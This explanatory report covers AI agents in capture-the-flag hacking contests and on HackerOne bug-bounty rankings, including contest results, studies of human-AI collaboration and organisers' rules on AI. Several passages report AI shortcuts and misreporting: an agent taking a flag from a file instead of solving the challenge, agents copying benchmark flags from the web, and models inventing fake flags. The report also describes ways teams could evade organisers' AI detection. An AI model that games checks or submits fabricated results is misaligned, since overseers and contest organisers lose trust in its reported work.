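CAI missed four flags. If each belonged to a different challenge, it completed 32 of the 36 challenges. 0ca lists three challenges that no AI team solved, two in binary exploitation and one involving a blockchain, which would account for at least three of CAI's missing flags. The top human-only team solved all three challenges.

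The comparison between 36 and 32 involves one team from each side. The human-only side had eight times as many active teams, so it had more chances to include an exceptional one.

### People directed the agents

People could watch and direct the AI teams' agents at NeuroGrid, so the teams were not autonomous entries. The agents connected to the contest through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI models to outside software. Hack The Box describes the teams as having a "human in the loop".

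0ca, for example, solved no challenges himself, but he restarted agents that had stopped and prompted them to try other approaches. He also changed models and harnesses as the contest went on. The free model solved eight challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then solved ten more in the same harness. He solved another five by working interactively with Claude in a code editor, until this became too expensive. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex added seven, one of them incomplete. 0ca calls his agent autonomous, but by the stricter definition his entry counts as an AI-augmented team.

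Some human-only teams may also have used AI. Hack The Box's *MCP Server options for admins* describes a setting that forbids AI in a contest, but acknowledges that some players already use AI. Switching off the official connection can't stop someone from pasting a challenge into a chatbot. Any hidden use would have reduced the measured AI advantage.

### How self-selection could produce the ratio

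Hack The Box calls NeuroGrid a controlled comparison. The challenges were the same, but nobody assigned teams to a side. To enter the AI contest, a team needed a working agent and a way to connect it, neither of which was needed for the human-only contest. 0ca already had software for Hack The Box contests and adapted it for the event. The top three AI teams also stood to win $50,000 in AI credits, which would have attracted serious builders.

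In this invented example, AI makes no difference. Each side has 100 active teams. An experienced team solves 18 of the 36 challenges and a novice team solves two, with or without an agent. The remaining teams try a challenge, fail and leave.

| | Human-only side | AI side |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced teams (18 solves each) | 10 | 41 |
| Novice teams (2 solves each) | 36 | 32 |
| Teams that solve nothing | 54 | 27 |
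| Total solves | 252 | 802 |
| Average solve rate per team | 7.0% | 22.3% |

In this hypothetical example, AI helps nobody, but the AI side's solve rate is still 3.2 times as high. As at NeuroGrid, 73% of teams on the AI side and 46% on the other side solve at least one challenge. The ratio drops to 2.0 without the teams that solved nothing, and to 1 among the top 10% of each side, because all those teams are experienced. The mix of entrants alone can therefore produce both a large overall advantage and a smaller one near the top.

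Hack The Box reports solve rates of 27% for AI teams and 16% for human-only teams. According to the cover of its report, these rates include only teams that completed at least one challenge. TechIntelPro attributes the 16% to "top" human-only teams, but that is hard to believe, because 16% is only about six solves per team and the winner solved 36.

Under the interpretation on the cover, the ratio among teams with at least one solve is 1.7. Including the teams that solved nothing lowers the averages to about 20% for AI-assisted teams and 7% for human-only teams, and raises the ratio to 2.7. Much of the headline advantage therefore comes from the larger share of human-only teams that tried a challenge and solved none. The method of averaging ratios probably explains most of the remaining difference between 2.7 and 3.2.

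AI may still have helped a great deal, and may even be why fewer AI teams finished with nothing. At NeuroGrid the top AI teams kept an advantage of 1.69, whereas the example predicts none. But that figure covers only about six AI teams, which may have been more skilled than the 48 or so human-only teams. To measure the effect of AI, an organiser would have to assign access to it at random.

The workforce advice in Hack The Box's report treats all teams as a guide to early-career staff, the top 25% as mid-career and the top 5% as elite, but a team's rank doesn't show its members' career stages. A team could also be one person. In *Neurogrid CTF*, diemoeve describes competing alone on the human-only side and finishing in the top four.

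### Agents on the leading business teams

By 2026, agents had become common on the strongest teams in another Hack The Box contest, the Global Cyber Skills Benchmark for companies' security staff. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* counts 93 agent accounts on 54 teams. Seventeen of the top 25 teams had at least one, but only 16 of the next 75 did. Agent accounts made up 2.7% of registered accounts and earned 4.6% of the points.

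The contest has also changed over time.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time of a solve, from the start of the contest | 26.1 hours | 16.3 hours | 13.8 hours |
| Teams that solved every challenge | 2 | 3 | 15 |

Hack The Box warns that these data can't isolate a cause, because the number and mix of challenges changed, as did the competitors, their preparation and their tools. Strong teams may have been the first to adopt agents, and Hack The Box cautions that the presence of agents on leading teams doesn't prove that agents made those teams better. Woollacott (2026) quotes this caution in *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box*.

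The timing isn't clear evidence that agents caused these changes either. About 80% of the fall in the median solve time came between 2024 and 2025, while almost all of the rise in full completions came a year later. If agents had caused both changes, they might have happened together, although agents could have sped up easy work before they became useful on the hardest challenges.

The agent accounts earned too few points to explain much of the overall change. However, Hack The Box attributes a flag to AI only if an agent account submitted it. Someone who solved a challenge with a chatbot and submitted the flag from their own account would count as human, so the figures probably understate the use of AI.

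Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, observes that the teams most in need of help mostly did not use agents. She quotes Haris Pylarinos, chief executive of Hack The Box, which sells training in hands-on skills, as saying that these skills become more important as agents improve.

### How students used an AI assistant

Hack The Box's figures show who used AI and how they placed, but not what they asked it to do. Researchers at IBM and William & Mary, a university in Virginia, collected that information at a 24-hour campus contest. Their paper, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, describes 41 of the 95 players, all volunteers. Most of the 41 were undergraduates, and 17 had never entered a CTF.

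The contest had 17 challenges, all new, worth a total of 7,700 points. The volunteers could use CTFriend, a chat assistant that let them choose among three Claude models: Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and the weaker Haiku 3.5. The researchers studied 2,299 messages from 38 volunteers.

People used the assistant differently from how they had planned. Before the contest, 80% expected to work by trial and error, but the most common approach was to paste in a whole challenge and ask the assistant to solve it. Most had also said they preferred to understand AI-written commands before running them, but they usually ran a command immediately and sent back the output, with a median delay of 23 seconds. They rejected fewer than 1% of the suggested commands.

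Handing the AI a whole challenge could still be a good tactic. Higher-scoring teams did so early, perhaps to collect easy points, and later broke the harder challenges into smaller tasks. Lower-scoring teams went from asking specific questions to making requests such as "What should I try next?" The overall shift towards giving the AI more of the work therefore came mainly from lower-scoring teams and people with less AI experience.

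Good users also told the assistant things it couldn't see, such as an error message, a theory about the flaw or an apparently deliberate delay in a server's replies. Weaker users often left out this information and then spent a long time following a wrong idea. Some of the lowest-scoring teams asked for the same solution again and again in one conversation. The study reports a 13% success rate for this, but its appendix defines the figure as a failure rate, so it is unclear how often this worked.

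Users with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks whose outcome the researchers could determine, compared with 27% for those with less. They also ran into fewer AI errors. Novice AI users accounted for 91% of the problems with the models' safety restrictions. One novice simply asked for a target's social security number.

These differences suggest that skill in using AI matters. But the study measured AI experience by how many security challenges people said they had already solved with AI, so people with high scores had also practised solving security challenges. One researcher classified all the conversations, and a second person might have judged some of them differently.

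One participant with no experience in any of the contest's fields still used the assistant well. This player kept asking for explanations, used the answers to write better requests, solved several challenges and came second among the participants with no expertise.

### Twelve agents on the same challenges

The researchers also tested four harnesses with each of the three Claude models, making 12 autonomous configurations. Two of the harnesses, the NYU and Cybench agents, are research systems for CTF challenges. The other two are Claude Code and a proprietary agent from one of the leading AI teams at NeuroGrid. Each configuration had up to three attempts at every challenge, within a spending limit. The table gives the number of challenges solved out of 17.

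| Harness | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proprietary agent with Sonnet 4.5 earned 4,900 points for about $95, which would have put it second among the human teams. Claude Code with the same model earned 4,600 points, enough for third place, and the proprietary agent with Opus 4.1 would have come fifth.

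These places are hypothetical because the agents ran alongside the contest rather than in it. Testing 12 configurations also gave the agents more chances to do well than a single entry would, although the results of the next two configurations suggest that the best one's second place was not just luck. The field was much weaker than at an expert event. The study's percentages imply that about 43 teams took part. Some of them had CTFriend, so the agents were not being compared only with people without AI.

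The researchers say the winning agent ran for about four hours, while people had 24. But its average times per challenge add up to nearly 15 hours. The four-hour figure may leave out much of the time the agent spent on challenges it failed to solve.

The proprietary agent's developers then returned to its five unsolved challenges and gave it occasional human help. It solved two more and reached 5,700 points, above every human team. In one of the two, the program needed a graphical display, but the agent had only a text terminal and used up its budget trying to make the program run. A person told it to study the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked and suggested looking at more of the program, and the agent did the rest of the work itself. The human teams didn't have this extra time, so first place is not a fair ranking, but the second attempt shows that the agent needed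 little help to get past some failures.

### Was human prompting the bottleneck?

The study argues that the students, rather than the models' reasoning, often limited how well human teams did. The students had access to the same models as the agents, yet the best agents beat most teams. In the students' conversations with the models, vague requests and missing information often accompanied failure. Agents avoid these problems because they write their own instructions and collect their own information.

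The evidence supports part of this argument, but who wrote the prompts was not the only difference between agents and students. Agents could run commands themselves, while the students described in the logs had to pass commands and results between the assistant and a computer, as a researcher had first done for Claude at picoCTF.

The agents' results depended heavily on their tools, even though no human prompted them during the attempts. With Sonnet 4.5, they solved between three and 12 challenges, depending on the harness. The weaker harnesses restricted how the model could use tools, and neither the NYU nor the Cybench agent could maintain the interactive sessions that the web challenges required. Model quality also mattered, since even the best harness solved only three challenges with Haiku 3.5.

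At first sight, Hack The Box's finding that the best teams gained the most speed fits the argument. If directing an AI well takes skill, experts should benefit more than novices. The smaller solve-rate advantage among top teams is consistent with this, because a team that can already solve 30 of 36 challenges can solve at most a fifth more, but it can still become several times faster.

However, Hack The Box grouped teams by their final rank, not by their expertise. A high-ranking AI team may have had skilled people, a better harness or more money. 0ca, for example, limited his spending and waited until the last day to try Codex, which solved two hard and two medium challenges. He says next time he would run several agents in parallel from the start. His prompts may have mattered less than his choice of tools and his budget.

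Xi and colleagues compared three ways of using language models in the standard track of their 2025 student competition. The track had 16 challenges and lasted ten days. The averages below cover only teams with at least one valid solve.

| How the team worked | Teams | Average solves | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prompted a model and ran the tools | 17 | 2.7 | 1–8 |
| Autonomous agent | 2 | 5.5 | 5–6 |
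| Mixture of both | 3 | 7.7 | 5–9 |

The order matches the William & Mary and IBM results, in which agents beat most people and a little human help improved the best agent. But teams chose their own method, and the organisers' extra credit for autonomous systems may have attracted the stronger programmers. Five teams are also too few to show how well the two more automated methods work.

The reverse engineering results give the clearest hint of what people can add. The two autonomous teams solved none of the three challenges in that category, while the three mixed teams together solved four out of a possible nine. But the autonomous teams did better than the mixed teams in web challenges, so human involvement was not always an advantage. Prompting a model by hand did not always hold a team back. The best team that worked this way solved eight challenges, more than either autonomous team.

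## Open hacking contests in 2026 and their rules on AI

At BSidesSF 2026, a jeopardy contest held alongside a San Francisco security conference, 16 of the 688 teams solved every challenge. A year earlier, only the winner had come close to solving them all. Speed decided the ranking among the 16, and the winning team used an AI system that ran several models at once. Harder contests in 2026 still had challenges that agents could not solve alone, and an autonomous agent in the Codegate final in Seoul placed 18th out of 21. Some organisers banned AI, some gave teams that avoided it their own ranking, and others made it part of the contest.

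### Racing several models at BSidesSF

*CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), written by a player from the security consultancy Include Security, describes the challenges as easy to medium and not much easier than the year before. At least 25 teams solved each one. The top ten teams had automated the whole process and solved most challenges within minutes of release. The player, who had come fifth competing alone in 2025, guessed that they would have placed about 75th in 2026 without AI.

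The player used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, a one-line prompt and a $100-a-month subscription. The player ran each challenge in its own window, moved between the windows and sometimes suggested a different approach. This method solved almost every challenge but was too slow for the top ten. The leading teams' software watched the contest site, started several agents on each new challenge and submitted the flags automatically.

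Veria Labs, a company that builds hacking agents, won the contest. According to its *CTF Agent*, the company built its system in a weekend and used it to solve all 52 challenges. Shapira (2026) confirmed the first-place finish and the 16-way tie from the public standings in *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*.

For each challenge, the system starts several models at once, each with its own isolated set of tools, and stops when one finds the flag. Another language model, the coordinator, monitors the attempts and shares useful findings between them. If one model gets stuck, the coordinator sends it a new prompt with the others' findings. Include Security reports that GPT-5.4-mini quickly solved the easiest challenges, while Claude Opus 4.6 was slow but reasoned most deeply.

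Racing several models on the same challenge helps most when they fail on different challenges. If three models each solve 60% of a set and their failures are unrelated, together they will solve 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% of it on average. If they all fail on the same challenges, the total stays at 60%. Even then, racing saves time because the team needs only the fastest successful attempt, but it pays for every attempt, including those it discards.

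The design's main advantage at BSidesSF was speed, since 15 other teams also solved every challenge. The scoreboard doesn't show how much the coordinator or the people who built the system contributed to the result. Veria Labs' founders came from the team that CTFtime ranked first in the United States in 2024 and 2025. The company calls its system autonomous, but people may have helped with a few challenges that involved searching for public information online. Include Security says these were the only challenges that Claude Code and Codex could not solve.

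### An unattended entry at BearcatCTF

At BearcatCTF 2026, another jeopardy contest, a system of three agents solved 40 of 44 challenges and placed 20th of 362 teams. Its builders, Orange and Wu, report these figures in *24 Hours, 40 Challenges* and say the system ran for 24 hours without human intervention. They also write that they "fed" it the challenges in rough order of priority, starting with the categories where they expected quick results. If they did this during the contest, people were still making some strategic decisions.

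The three agents divided the work instead of racing each other. The first, running on Claude Opus, planned the attack on each challenge and decided when to change approach. The second ran on Claude Sonnet and wrote and executed the code. The third, running on the cheaper Claude Haiku, recorded techniques that worked and passed them to the second agent when a similar challenge came up. A shared file held the findings and the current plan, so the planner could continue after its context window filled up.

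Orange and Wu believe the shared notes helped solve later challenges faster. They say the eighth cryptography challenge took much less time than the first, although the two were about equally difficult. There was no second run without notes for comparison, so this is only their impression.

The builders had also set up an automatic review of any challenge solved in under three minutes. It caught one case where the agent had found the flag in a text file in the challenge folder without attacking the program. The builders made the agent solve the challenge properly, although the scoring server would have accepted the flag either way.

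The same problem affects tests on old challenges. Shapira describes CTFusion, a research project that gave an agent web access while it worked on a public benchmark. The logs contained 63 cases of the agent copying a flag from the web. In the project's main comparison, agents solved an average of 14.4% of the benchmark's challenges but 6.3% of new ones in five live contests.

The BearcatCTF system missed four challenges. Two depended on fine details in images, one depended on repeated web searches, and the fourth was a hard binary exploitation challenge. Orange and Wu expect better tools to solve the first three, but think the fourth will need a stronger model.

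### What agents did at the expert contests

There is much less evidence from the contests that attract the best teams, and most of it concerns people working with agents. DiceCTF's 2026 qualifier convinced many players that AI had changed the competition. sylvie, who led challenge design for a later contest at the Rochester Institute of Technology, reports a widespread view that nobody could place well at DiceCTF without handing at least some challenges to AI. Macaulay and colleagues' findings on DiceCTF's binary exploitation challenges are consistent with that view, but no published result appears to show where an unassisted agent would have placed.

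No PlaidCTF organiser or entrant seems to have published an agent's result from 2026. The latest available result is therefore Claude's score of zero in 2025, from a model that is now several generations old.

At hxp CTF in December 2025, agents could apparently solve the cryptography challenges on their own, but Include Security writes that AI can't solve most challenges at hxp or DEF CON autonomously. At the DEF CON final in August 2025, language models gave teams major help in solving two challenges but were of little use on the rest. Challenges that agents can't solve keep their high point values, so they still determine who wins.

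Include Security also asked members of Organizers, a leading team that now plays less often, what agents still find difficult. They mentioned puzzles that require guesswork, though people tend to dislike those. Agents also struggle with the inner workings of poorly documented software, especially when the documentation contradicts the code. Some areas of cryptography are harder for agents than others because players have published fewer solutions for models to learn from.

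A new group, the Benevolent Bureau of Birds, ran the DEF CON qualifier on 22–24 May 2026. It restricted and penalised entries that relied on AI alone, according to 이's report for the Korean news agency Newspim, *韓 화이트해커, 데프콘 CTF 34에서 2위·3위 달성…2022년 이후 최고 성적 기록*. Teams could use AI if people led the work. A joint Brazilian team of about 73 people, which declared this policy, solved 20 challenges and came 28th of 686. *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026), by CloudLabs UFSCar, one of the team's member groups, describes two challenges in detail.

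In one challenge, the team had a radio recording from an invented classroom system for answering quizzes. An agent found a pattern of 32 possible tones that fitted the signal well but was wrong. When the decoded text made no sense, the players had agents try many other readings, such as student numbers and coded answers, but none worked. The recording held only a series of tones, most of them meaningless, with the letters of the flag among them. People and agents had both assumed that a quiz system must record who gave each answer, so the agents searched thoroughly for data that wasn't there.

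The other challenge consisted of photographs of paper strips printed with fragments of network traffic. Players typed in the contents by hand and found that an eight-character code they needed was missing. One player noticed that a checksum, a number computed from a whole message to detect errors, depended on the missing characters. The checksum could narrow about 4.3 billion possible codes to 34,800 if the team knew exactly when the message was sent. After two players tried the wrong time, another asked an agent to work out the time from other timestamps in the traffic, and its answer led to the flag.

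Twelve teams reached the final, an attack-defence contest in Las Vegas on 7–9 August. The organisers allowed unrestricted use of AI, including agents. 이 reports that two Korean human teams, 0x4b52 and SuperDiceCodeLovers, came second and third. No separate result for an autonomous entry appears to have been published, so the final doesn't show how an agent working alone would have done against the other finalists.

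### The KAIST agent at Codegate

The Codegate 2026 final in Seoul does provide such a result, although in the jeopardy format. The Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) and the Codegate Security Forum built an agent called AI Hacker, which took part as a special guest, according to The Korea Times' *Mind against machine* (2026).

*KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경* (김, 2026), reported from the hall for ZDNet Korea, describes the contest, which ran for 24 hours from 10 a.m. on 23 July. The agent had to analyse the challenges, plan its approach and look for vulnerabilities without human intervention. It competed against 20 human teams: the previous year's champion and 19 from an online qualifier. The security company Enki WhiteHat wrote all the challenges.

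| Time | The agent's place |
|---|---|
| 23 July, 11 a.m. | 18th, with 750 points |
| 23 July, 2 p.m. | 7th |
| End of the contest, 24 July | 18th |

An organiser told 김 that the agent had briefly ranked higher than seventh. Its rise and fall resemble Claude's run at the Airbnb contest, where Claude started fast and then stalled for a long time. But the early places at Codegate are unreliable, because the organisers said many teams had solved challenges and were still checking their answers before submitting them. Seventh place may therefore overstate how well the agent was doing. The agent could also have lost points later without making any mistake, because challenges lost value as other teams solved them.

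유 (2026) reports the final place in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, an article for the Korean news site Newsway, and presents it as a sign that AI can't yet match human strategy and judgement on complex problems. The article also says that skilful combination of several AI models decided who won, so the agent was apparently competing with people who had agents of their own. Finishing ahead of three finalists is respectable, though the agent did not have to qualify.

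The Korea Times, in an article it produced with help from generative AI, says the agent also searched for patches. That doesn't fit the format 김 describes, in which teams scored by submitting flags.

### The dispute over AI in contests

Many organisers think agents spoil contests as a way to learn. The organisers of LakeCTF, a contest at the Swiss university EPFL, write in *The no-LLM policy* that the best way to compete is now to improve one's agents rather than study a subject, and they call this "insane". They say beginners see little reason to learn when their peers can have a chatbot solve the challenge at once. They also say challenge authors lose interest in writing puzzles that a machine will solve before any person has enjoyed them.

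UMassCTF, a contest at the University of Massachusetts, takes a milder view. Its organisers are excited about what language models can do for security, but say that agents solve the easy and medium challenges that beginners learn from. Some teams use agents only because they would otherwise fall behind, even if they would prefer a contest without AI.

A related complaint is that rankings now reflect spending. Debono (2026), in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, calls jeopardy contests "pay-to-win" because a team that can afford more model use can make more attempts. BSidesSF partly supports this. A $100 subscription was enough to solve nearly every challenge there, but money mattered more near the top of the rankings, where extra agents saved minutes that decided the order.

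Other organisers treat AI as a normal part of security work. OWASP's *The Fine Print*, the rules of a contest to find and patch flaws in web applications, encourages entrants to use AI tools and says that this is not a shortcut. At DEF CON 2026, AI Village's *HalCTF* announced a contest in which people could not interact with the targets directly and had to build agents to attack them. The organisers said they had removed the advantage of expensive hardware, which addresses the complaint about spending without excluding agents.

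Another argument for allowing AI is the old principle that players may use any tool to get the flag. Debuggers and programs that search for flaws automatically have long been acceptable. LakeCTF's organisers say they sympathise with this principle but no longer consider it sustainable.

Debono agrees with the critics about the problem, but he wants organisers to keep allowing AI and design challenges in which human decisions still affect the result. He works for OtterSec, a security company that has set aside $100,000 for new contest formats. Shapira, an active player who works for the software company Jamf, would rather have two kinds of contest. One would be open to agents and measure things such as cost and reliability, and the other would exclude generative AI so that people could enjoy solving puzzles themselves. He admits that the boundary is hard to draw, since a player might use a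 model only to complete a line of code or explain a tool's manual.

The claim about learning rests mainly on what players and organisers have seen. Measuring the damage would require comparing beginners who used AI with beginners who didn't, and testing both groups later without it. In the William & Mary and IBM study, one inexperienced participant used an assistant's explanations to solve several challenges, so the effect may depend on whether a player asks for an explanation or only for the flag.

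### Bans, separate rankings and new kinds of challenge

KalmarCTF had a separate ranking for teams that declared they made little use of language models. The ranking carried no prizes, so teams had no material reason to lie. sylvie says players mostly praised the idea. It lets people who avoid AI compare themselves with similar players, but they still compete with agents for the prizes. UMassCTF set up an "Old Fashioned" division in response to similar concerns.

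KalmarCTF and LakeCTF also widened the gap in points between easy and hard challenges. Suppose the easiest are worth 10 points and the hardest 1,000. A team that solves one of the hardest by hand will beat a team whose agents solve 40 of the easiest, by 1,000 points to 400. If the values ranged from 100 to 500, the agents would win by 4,000 to 500. As Debono points out, this works only as long as some challenges are too hard for the agents. Once a model can solve the hardest challenges too, the wider gap favors the team that has the model.

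LakeCTF went further and banned all generative AI, including code completion but not translation software. Its organisers considered allowing only free models, or only chatbots without tools, but thought a complete ban would be clearer and feared that free models would soon be good enough to solve the challenges. They don't plan to enforce the ban, so there is no measure of how many teams comply. Players bring their own computers and could secretly run a model on them, so the organisers rely on trust, as they already do for the rule against sharing flags.

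RITSEC, the security club at the Rochester Institute of Technology, tried to strictly enforce limits on AI in its 2026 contest. Players could ask a model to explain a general concept but could not give it any challenge material. sylvie, who wrote 12 of the 36 challenges, designed several to take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes but a language model almost no time. In one, the program had to calculate numbers far too large for any computer, so players needed to recognise a mathematical shortcut. When a team solved one of these challenges very quickly, the organisers looked more closely at its other answers. Teams also had to submit flags immediately, so that they couldn't explain a burst of answers by saying they had saved them up.

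The organisers then asked teams they suspected how they had solved particular challenges. People who had done the work usually explained it with enthusiasm and had opinions about the puzzle. Others sent polished text and scripts that looked machine-written. Neither a fast solve nor a merely doubtful explanation was enough to disqualify a team.

The organisers caught more teams through invented flags than through any other sign of AI use. When a model can't solve a challenge, it may make up a flag that fits the theme and has the right format, as Claude did at PlaidCTF in 2025. A person working through the problem would have no reason to submit it. The organisers disqualified teams that submitted such flags and heard their explanations only if they appealed.

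RITSEC disqualified just over 100 of about 800 teams. Of the 50 teams then ranked highest on CTFtime, 36 took part and 28 were disqualified. The organisers mostly examined teams near the top of the scoreboard, so the share of all teams that broke the rule was probably higher than the roughly one in eight disqualified. About 20 teams appealed and one succeeded, which shows that the method can produce mistakes. The true number of mistakes is unknown because the organisers judged the appeals themselves. Some of the teams had not read the rules, and in others a few members had used AI without telling their teammates.

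According to sylvie, two of the disqualified teams appeared to belong to AI companies. Staff at Anthropic ran one, and the other identified itself as a team from the Chinese company Z.ai when it asked the organisers to lift its ban. sylvie accepts that companies will test models on published challenges, but objects to them taking scoreboard places in a small university contest that forbids it. Someone at Anthropic acknowledged the complaint and said the company was adding safeguards to prevent a repeat.

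This kind of detection depends on habits that newer models may lose. A team could also tell its agent to wait before submitting and to check each flag with the challenge's own program. Codegate's qualifier used a check that doesn't depend on speed. Under the rules on CTFtime, the top 25 teams had to send in written solutions within 24 hours, and the organisers confirmed the finalists only after reading them. But a model can also write solutions, and a conversation about the work is harder to fake.

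Organisers have more control when everyone is in the same room. At a final in Singapore in April 2026, 50 people had six hours for five challenges. uzyn (2026), in *TISC @ DEF CON Singapore 2026 finals*, writes that the organisers had worked hard to make the challenges difficult for models such as Claude Opus and Mythos, and that the physical venue gave them options an online contest lacks. Debono suggests hardware puzzles for such events, or live rounds in which players share their screens. However, an in-person event can admit far fewer people than an online one.

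iCTF, a long-running contest from the University of California, Santa Barbara, instead added what its organisers call agentic challenges. UCSB ACTION's *Scoreboard from the iCTF 2026* (2026) describes them as a step towards keeping the contest up to date. Undergraduate teams submitted 284 correct flags and 2,318 wrong ones across 25 challenges, about eight wrong answers for every right one. That suggests a hard contest or a lot of guessing, but the totals cover every kind of challenge and can't show whether the new ones rewarded human skill.

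Debono wants to replace pass-or-fail scoring with scores that compare teams' results. In June 2026 he ran a challenge built around a shooting game. Teams had to work out how the game communicated with its server and then write programs to play it against one another. Each team found a different approach, and one won points by exploiting a weakness in a rival's program. Debono thinks the ranking reflected the teams' effort well, though he designed the challenge himself. He doesn't yet know how to apply the idea to web, cryptography or binary exploitation challenges, where finding the flaw has always been most of the task.

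## Contests on live systems: bug-bounty rankings and a university network

In June 2025 an AI system called XBOW reached first place in the US ranking of HackerOne, the bug-bounty platform. Tenzai, an Israeli start-up, led HackerOne's ranking for the third quarter of 2026 with a language model that anyone can download. Both searched systems that organisations depend on, whereas the AI Cyber Challenge used copies of open-source code with planted flaws. But a participant can climb a bug-bounty ranking by reporting many minor flaws, so first place may reflect volume more than skill. In 2025 a Stanford-led team had agents and professional testers search the same university network and gave extra points for difficult findings, and one agent came second.

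### How HackerOne counts

According to HackerOne's *Report States*, the organisation that owns a system decides whether a report about it is valid, although in some programmes a HackerOne analyst checks doubtful reports first. A report earns its 7 reputation points on acceptance, before anyone repairs the flaw. If the organisation later closes the report without resolving it, HackerOne takes the points back.

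A flaw's severity affects the score only through the payment for reporting it. A payment adds 50 points if it is at least one standard deviation (a measure of how much payments vary) above the programme's average, 25 if it is above average by less than that, and 15 or 10 if it is lower. The same $2,000 might add 50 points in a programme that usually pays little and 10 in one that usually pays a lot. Some programmes accept reports but pay nothing, and in those a critical flaw earns the same 7 points as a trivial one.

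A participant who files 100 valid reports, each with the lowest payment score, earns 100 × (7 + 10) = 1,700 points. That participant ranks above one who files 20 valid reports, each with the highest payment score, and earns 20 × (7 + 50) = 1,140 points.

HackerOne acknowledged this problem long before AI systems joined. Its *Expanding Reputation* concedes that the score "occasionally obscured quality over quantity" and introduces two measures to correct this, Signal and Impact, which the 90-day ranking also uses. Signal is the average reputation per report and runs from −10 to 7. Impact is the average reputation per payment, according to HackerOne's *Signal and Impact*. In the example, both participants have a perfect Signal of 7, but the first has an Impact of 10 and the second an Impact of 50.

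### XBOW's first place

The company XBOW makes an AI system of the same name for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. On 24 June 2025, the company announced that it led HackerOne's US ranking. HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins confirmed this in The Star's *One of the best hackers in the US is an AI bot* (2025) and said the list ranked participants by reputation. Some headlines left out "US", which made it sound as if XBOW ranked first worldwide.

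The ranking apparently covered a single quarter. XBOW says in *The Road to Top 1* that its success was surprising because it had no backlog of undecided reports from earlier quarters. Jacobs reports in *AI tool Xbow becomes first non-human to top ethical hacker leaderboard* that XBOW scored nearly 25% higher than the closest human.

XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports in all and gives the outcomes of 1,044.

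| Outcome | Reports | Points for the report itself |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and resolved | 130 | 7 |
| Accepted but not yet resolved | 303 | 7 |
| Duplicate of another report | 208 | 2, 0 or −5 |
| Informative, with no action needed | 209 | 0 |
| Not applicable | 36 | −5, or 0 if XBOW withdrew it |
| New or awaiting a decision | 158 | None yet |

Organisations had accepted 433 reports, or 41% of the total and 49% of those they had decided on. Many of the duplicates were probably real flaws too, but XBOW's own figures include 245 reports that organisations judged informative or not applicable, or that the company withdrew. This conflicts with XBOW's statement that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue. NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* gives a total of 285 reported vulnerabilities, which matches none of XBOW's figures.

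XBOW lost very few points for those 245 reports. Informative reports carry no penalty, and the 36 that were not applicable could have reduced its score by at most 180 points. The actual loss was smaller because XBOW's staff withdrew most of them. The 433 accepted reports were worth up to 3,031 points before any payments.

XBOW calls its system fully autonomous, but its security team reviewed every finding before submission because HackerOne's policy on automated tools required this. The company does not say how many findings the team held back, so the acceptance rate reflects the work of both the system and its reviewers. People also helped interpret the rules of bounty programmes, which software could not always read correctly. One programme did not allow automatic scanners and removed XBOW for that reason.

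Much of the system's advantage came from choosing which targets to test. HackerOne's customers offered hundreds of thousands of them, and XBOW's software scored each one by features such as login forms, protective software and underlying technology. A person could make the same judgements, but not about that many sites. The software also grouped websites that looked almost identical, so that the system didn't waste time testing each copy.

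XBOW tested each suspected flaw with what it calls validators before the human review. For example, if the system claimed it could make a website run an unauthorised script, an automated browser visited the page to see whether the script ran. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW's AI work and teaches at New York University, recommends checks that don't rely on AI, because language models often report flaws that don't exist. XBOW says some of its validators did use a language model.

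### Were the findings easy?

XBOW reports the severity of its submissions over 90 days: 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. One-third were high or critical, and nearly three-fifths were medium. These figures don't support the idea that XBOW won with trivial findings, but they also don't show how serious the accepted flaws were, because the total of 885 is about twice the number of reports that organisations had accepted. Even if the total includes every duplicate and undecided report, at least 70 must have been informative or not applicable.

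Dolan-Gavitt, posting as moyix, answered the objection in *XBOW, an autonomous penetration tester, has reached the top spot on HackerOne*, a discussion started by summarity on the forum Hacker News. He acknowledged that XBOW had found many cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run scripts in other people's browsers, but said this was mainly because such flaws are so common. He said many of the other findings were critical. When he added that all the reported vulnerabilities were real, another user asked whether organisations had closed all the reports as valid, which they had not.

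The objection is still partly valid under the scoring rules. XBOW says that most of its 303 accepted but unresolved reports went to vulnerability disclosure programmes, which usually pay nothing. If so, those reports earned 7 points each regardless of severity, and a large part of XBOW's score depended only on the number of valid findings.

HackerOne's assessment falls between the two sides. In *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, Prins writes that AI systems are getting better at finding low- and medium-severity flaws. In HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI*, he says they do well on flaws with predictable behaviour, some of which can be very serious, while individual researchers still find most of the high-impact ones. That comparison is weak evidence of skill, since individuals greatly outnumber AI systems on the platform. HackerOne also sells access to human researchers,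 so it has a commercial reason to stress their value. According to Jacobs, XBOW struggled with flaws that depend on what a business is trying to do, such as violations of privacy rules for a particular industry.

In August 2025 HackerOne began listing individuals separately from companies and other groups. This stopped AI companies from displacing individuals in the rankings, but the individuals' list still includes work done with AI help. In a survey for HackerOne's 2025 report, 70% of researchers said they used AI tools.

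Data from a second company show how much results can differ between highly ranked systems. FireCompass sells AI penetration testing. According to its *AI Pentest Agent Reaches HackerOne's Top 3 on a $5,000-a-Month Budget* (2026), the company's system submitted 150 reports between April and June 2026. Organisations accepted 19 of them (12.7%), and 58 were duplicates. The experiment cost $5,000 a month, or about $790 per accepted report over the quarter.

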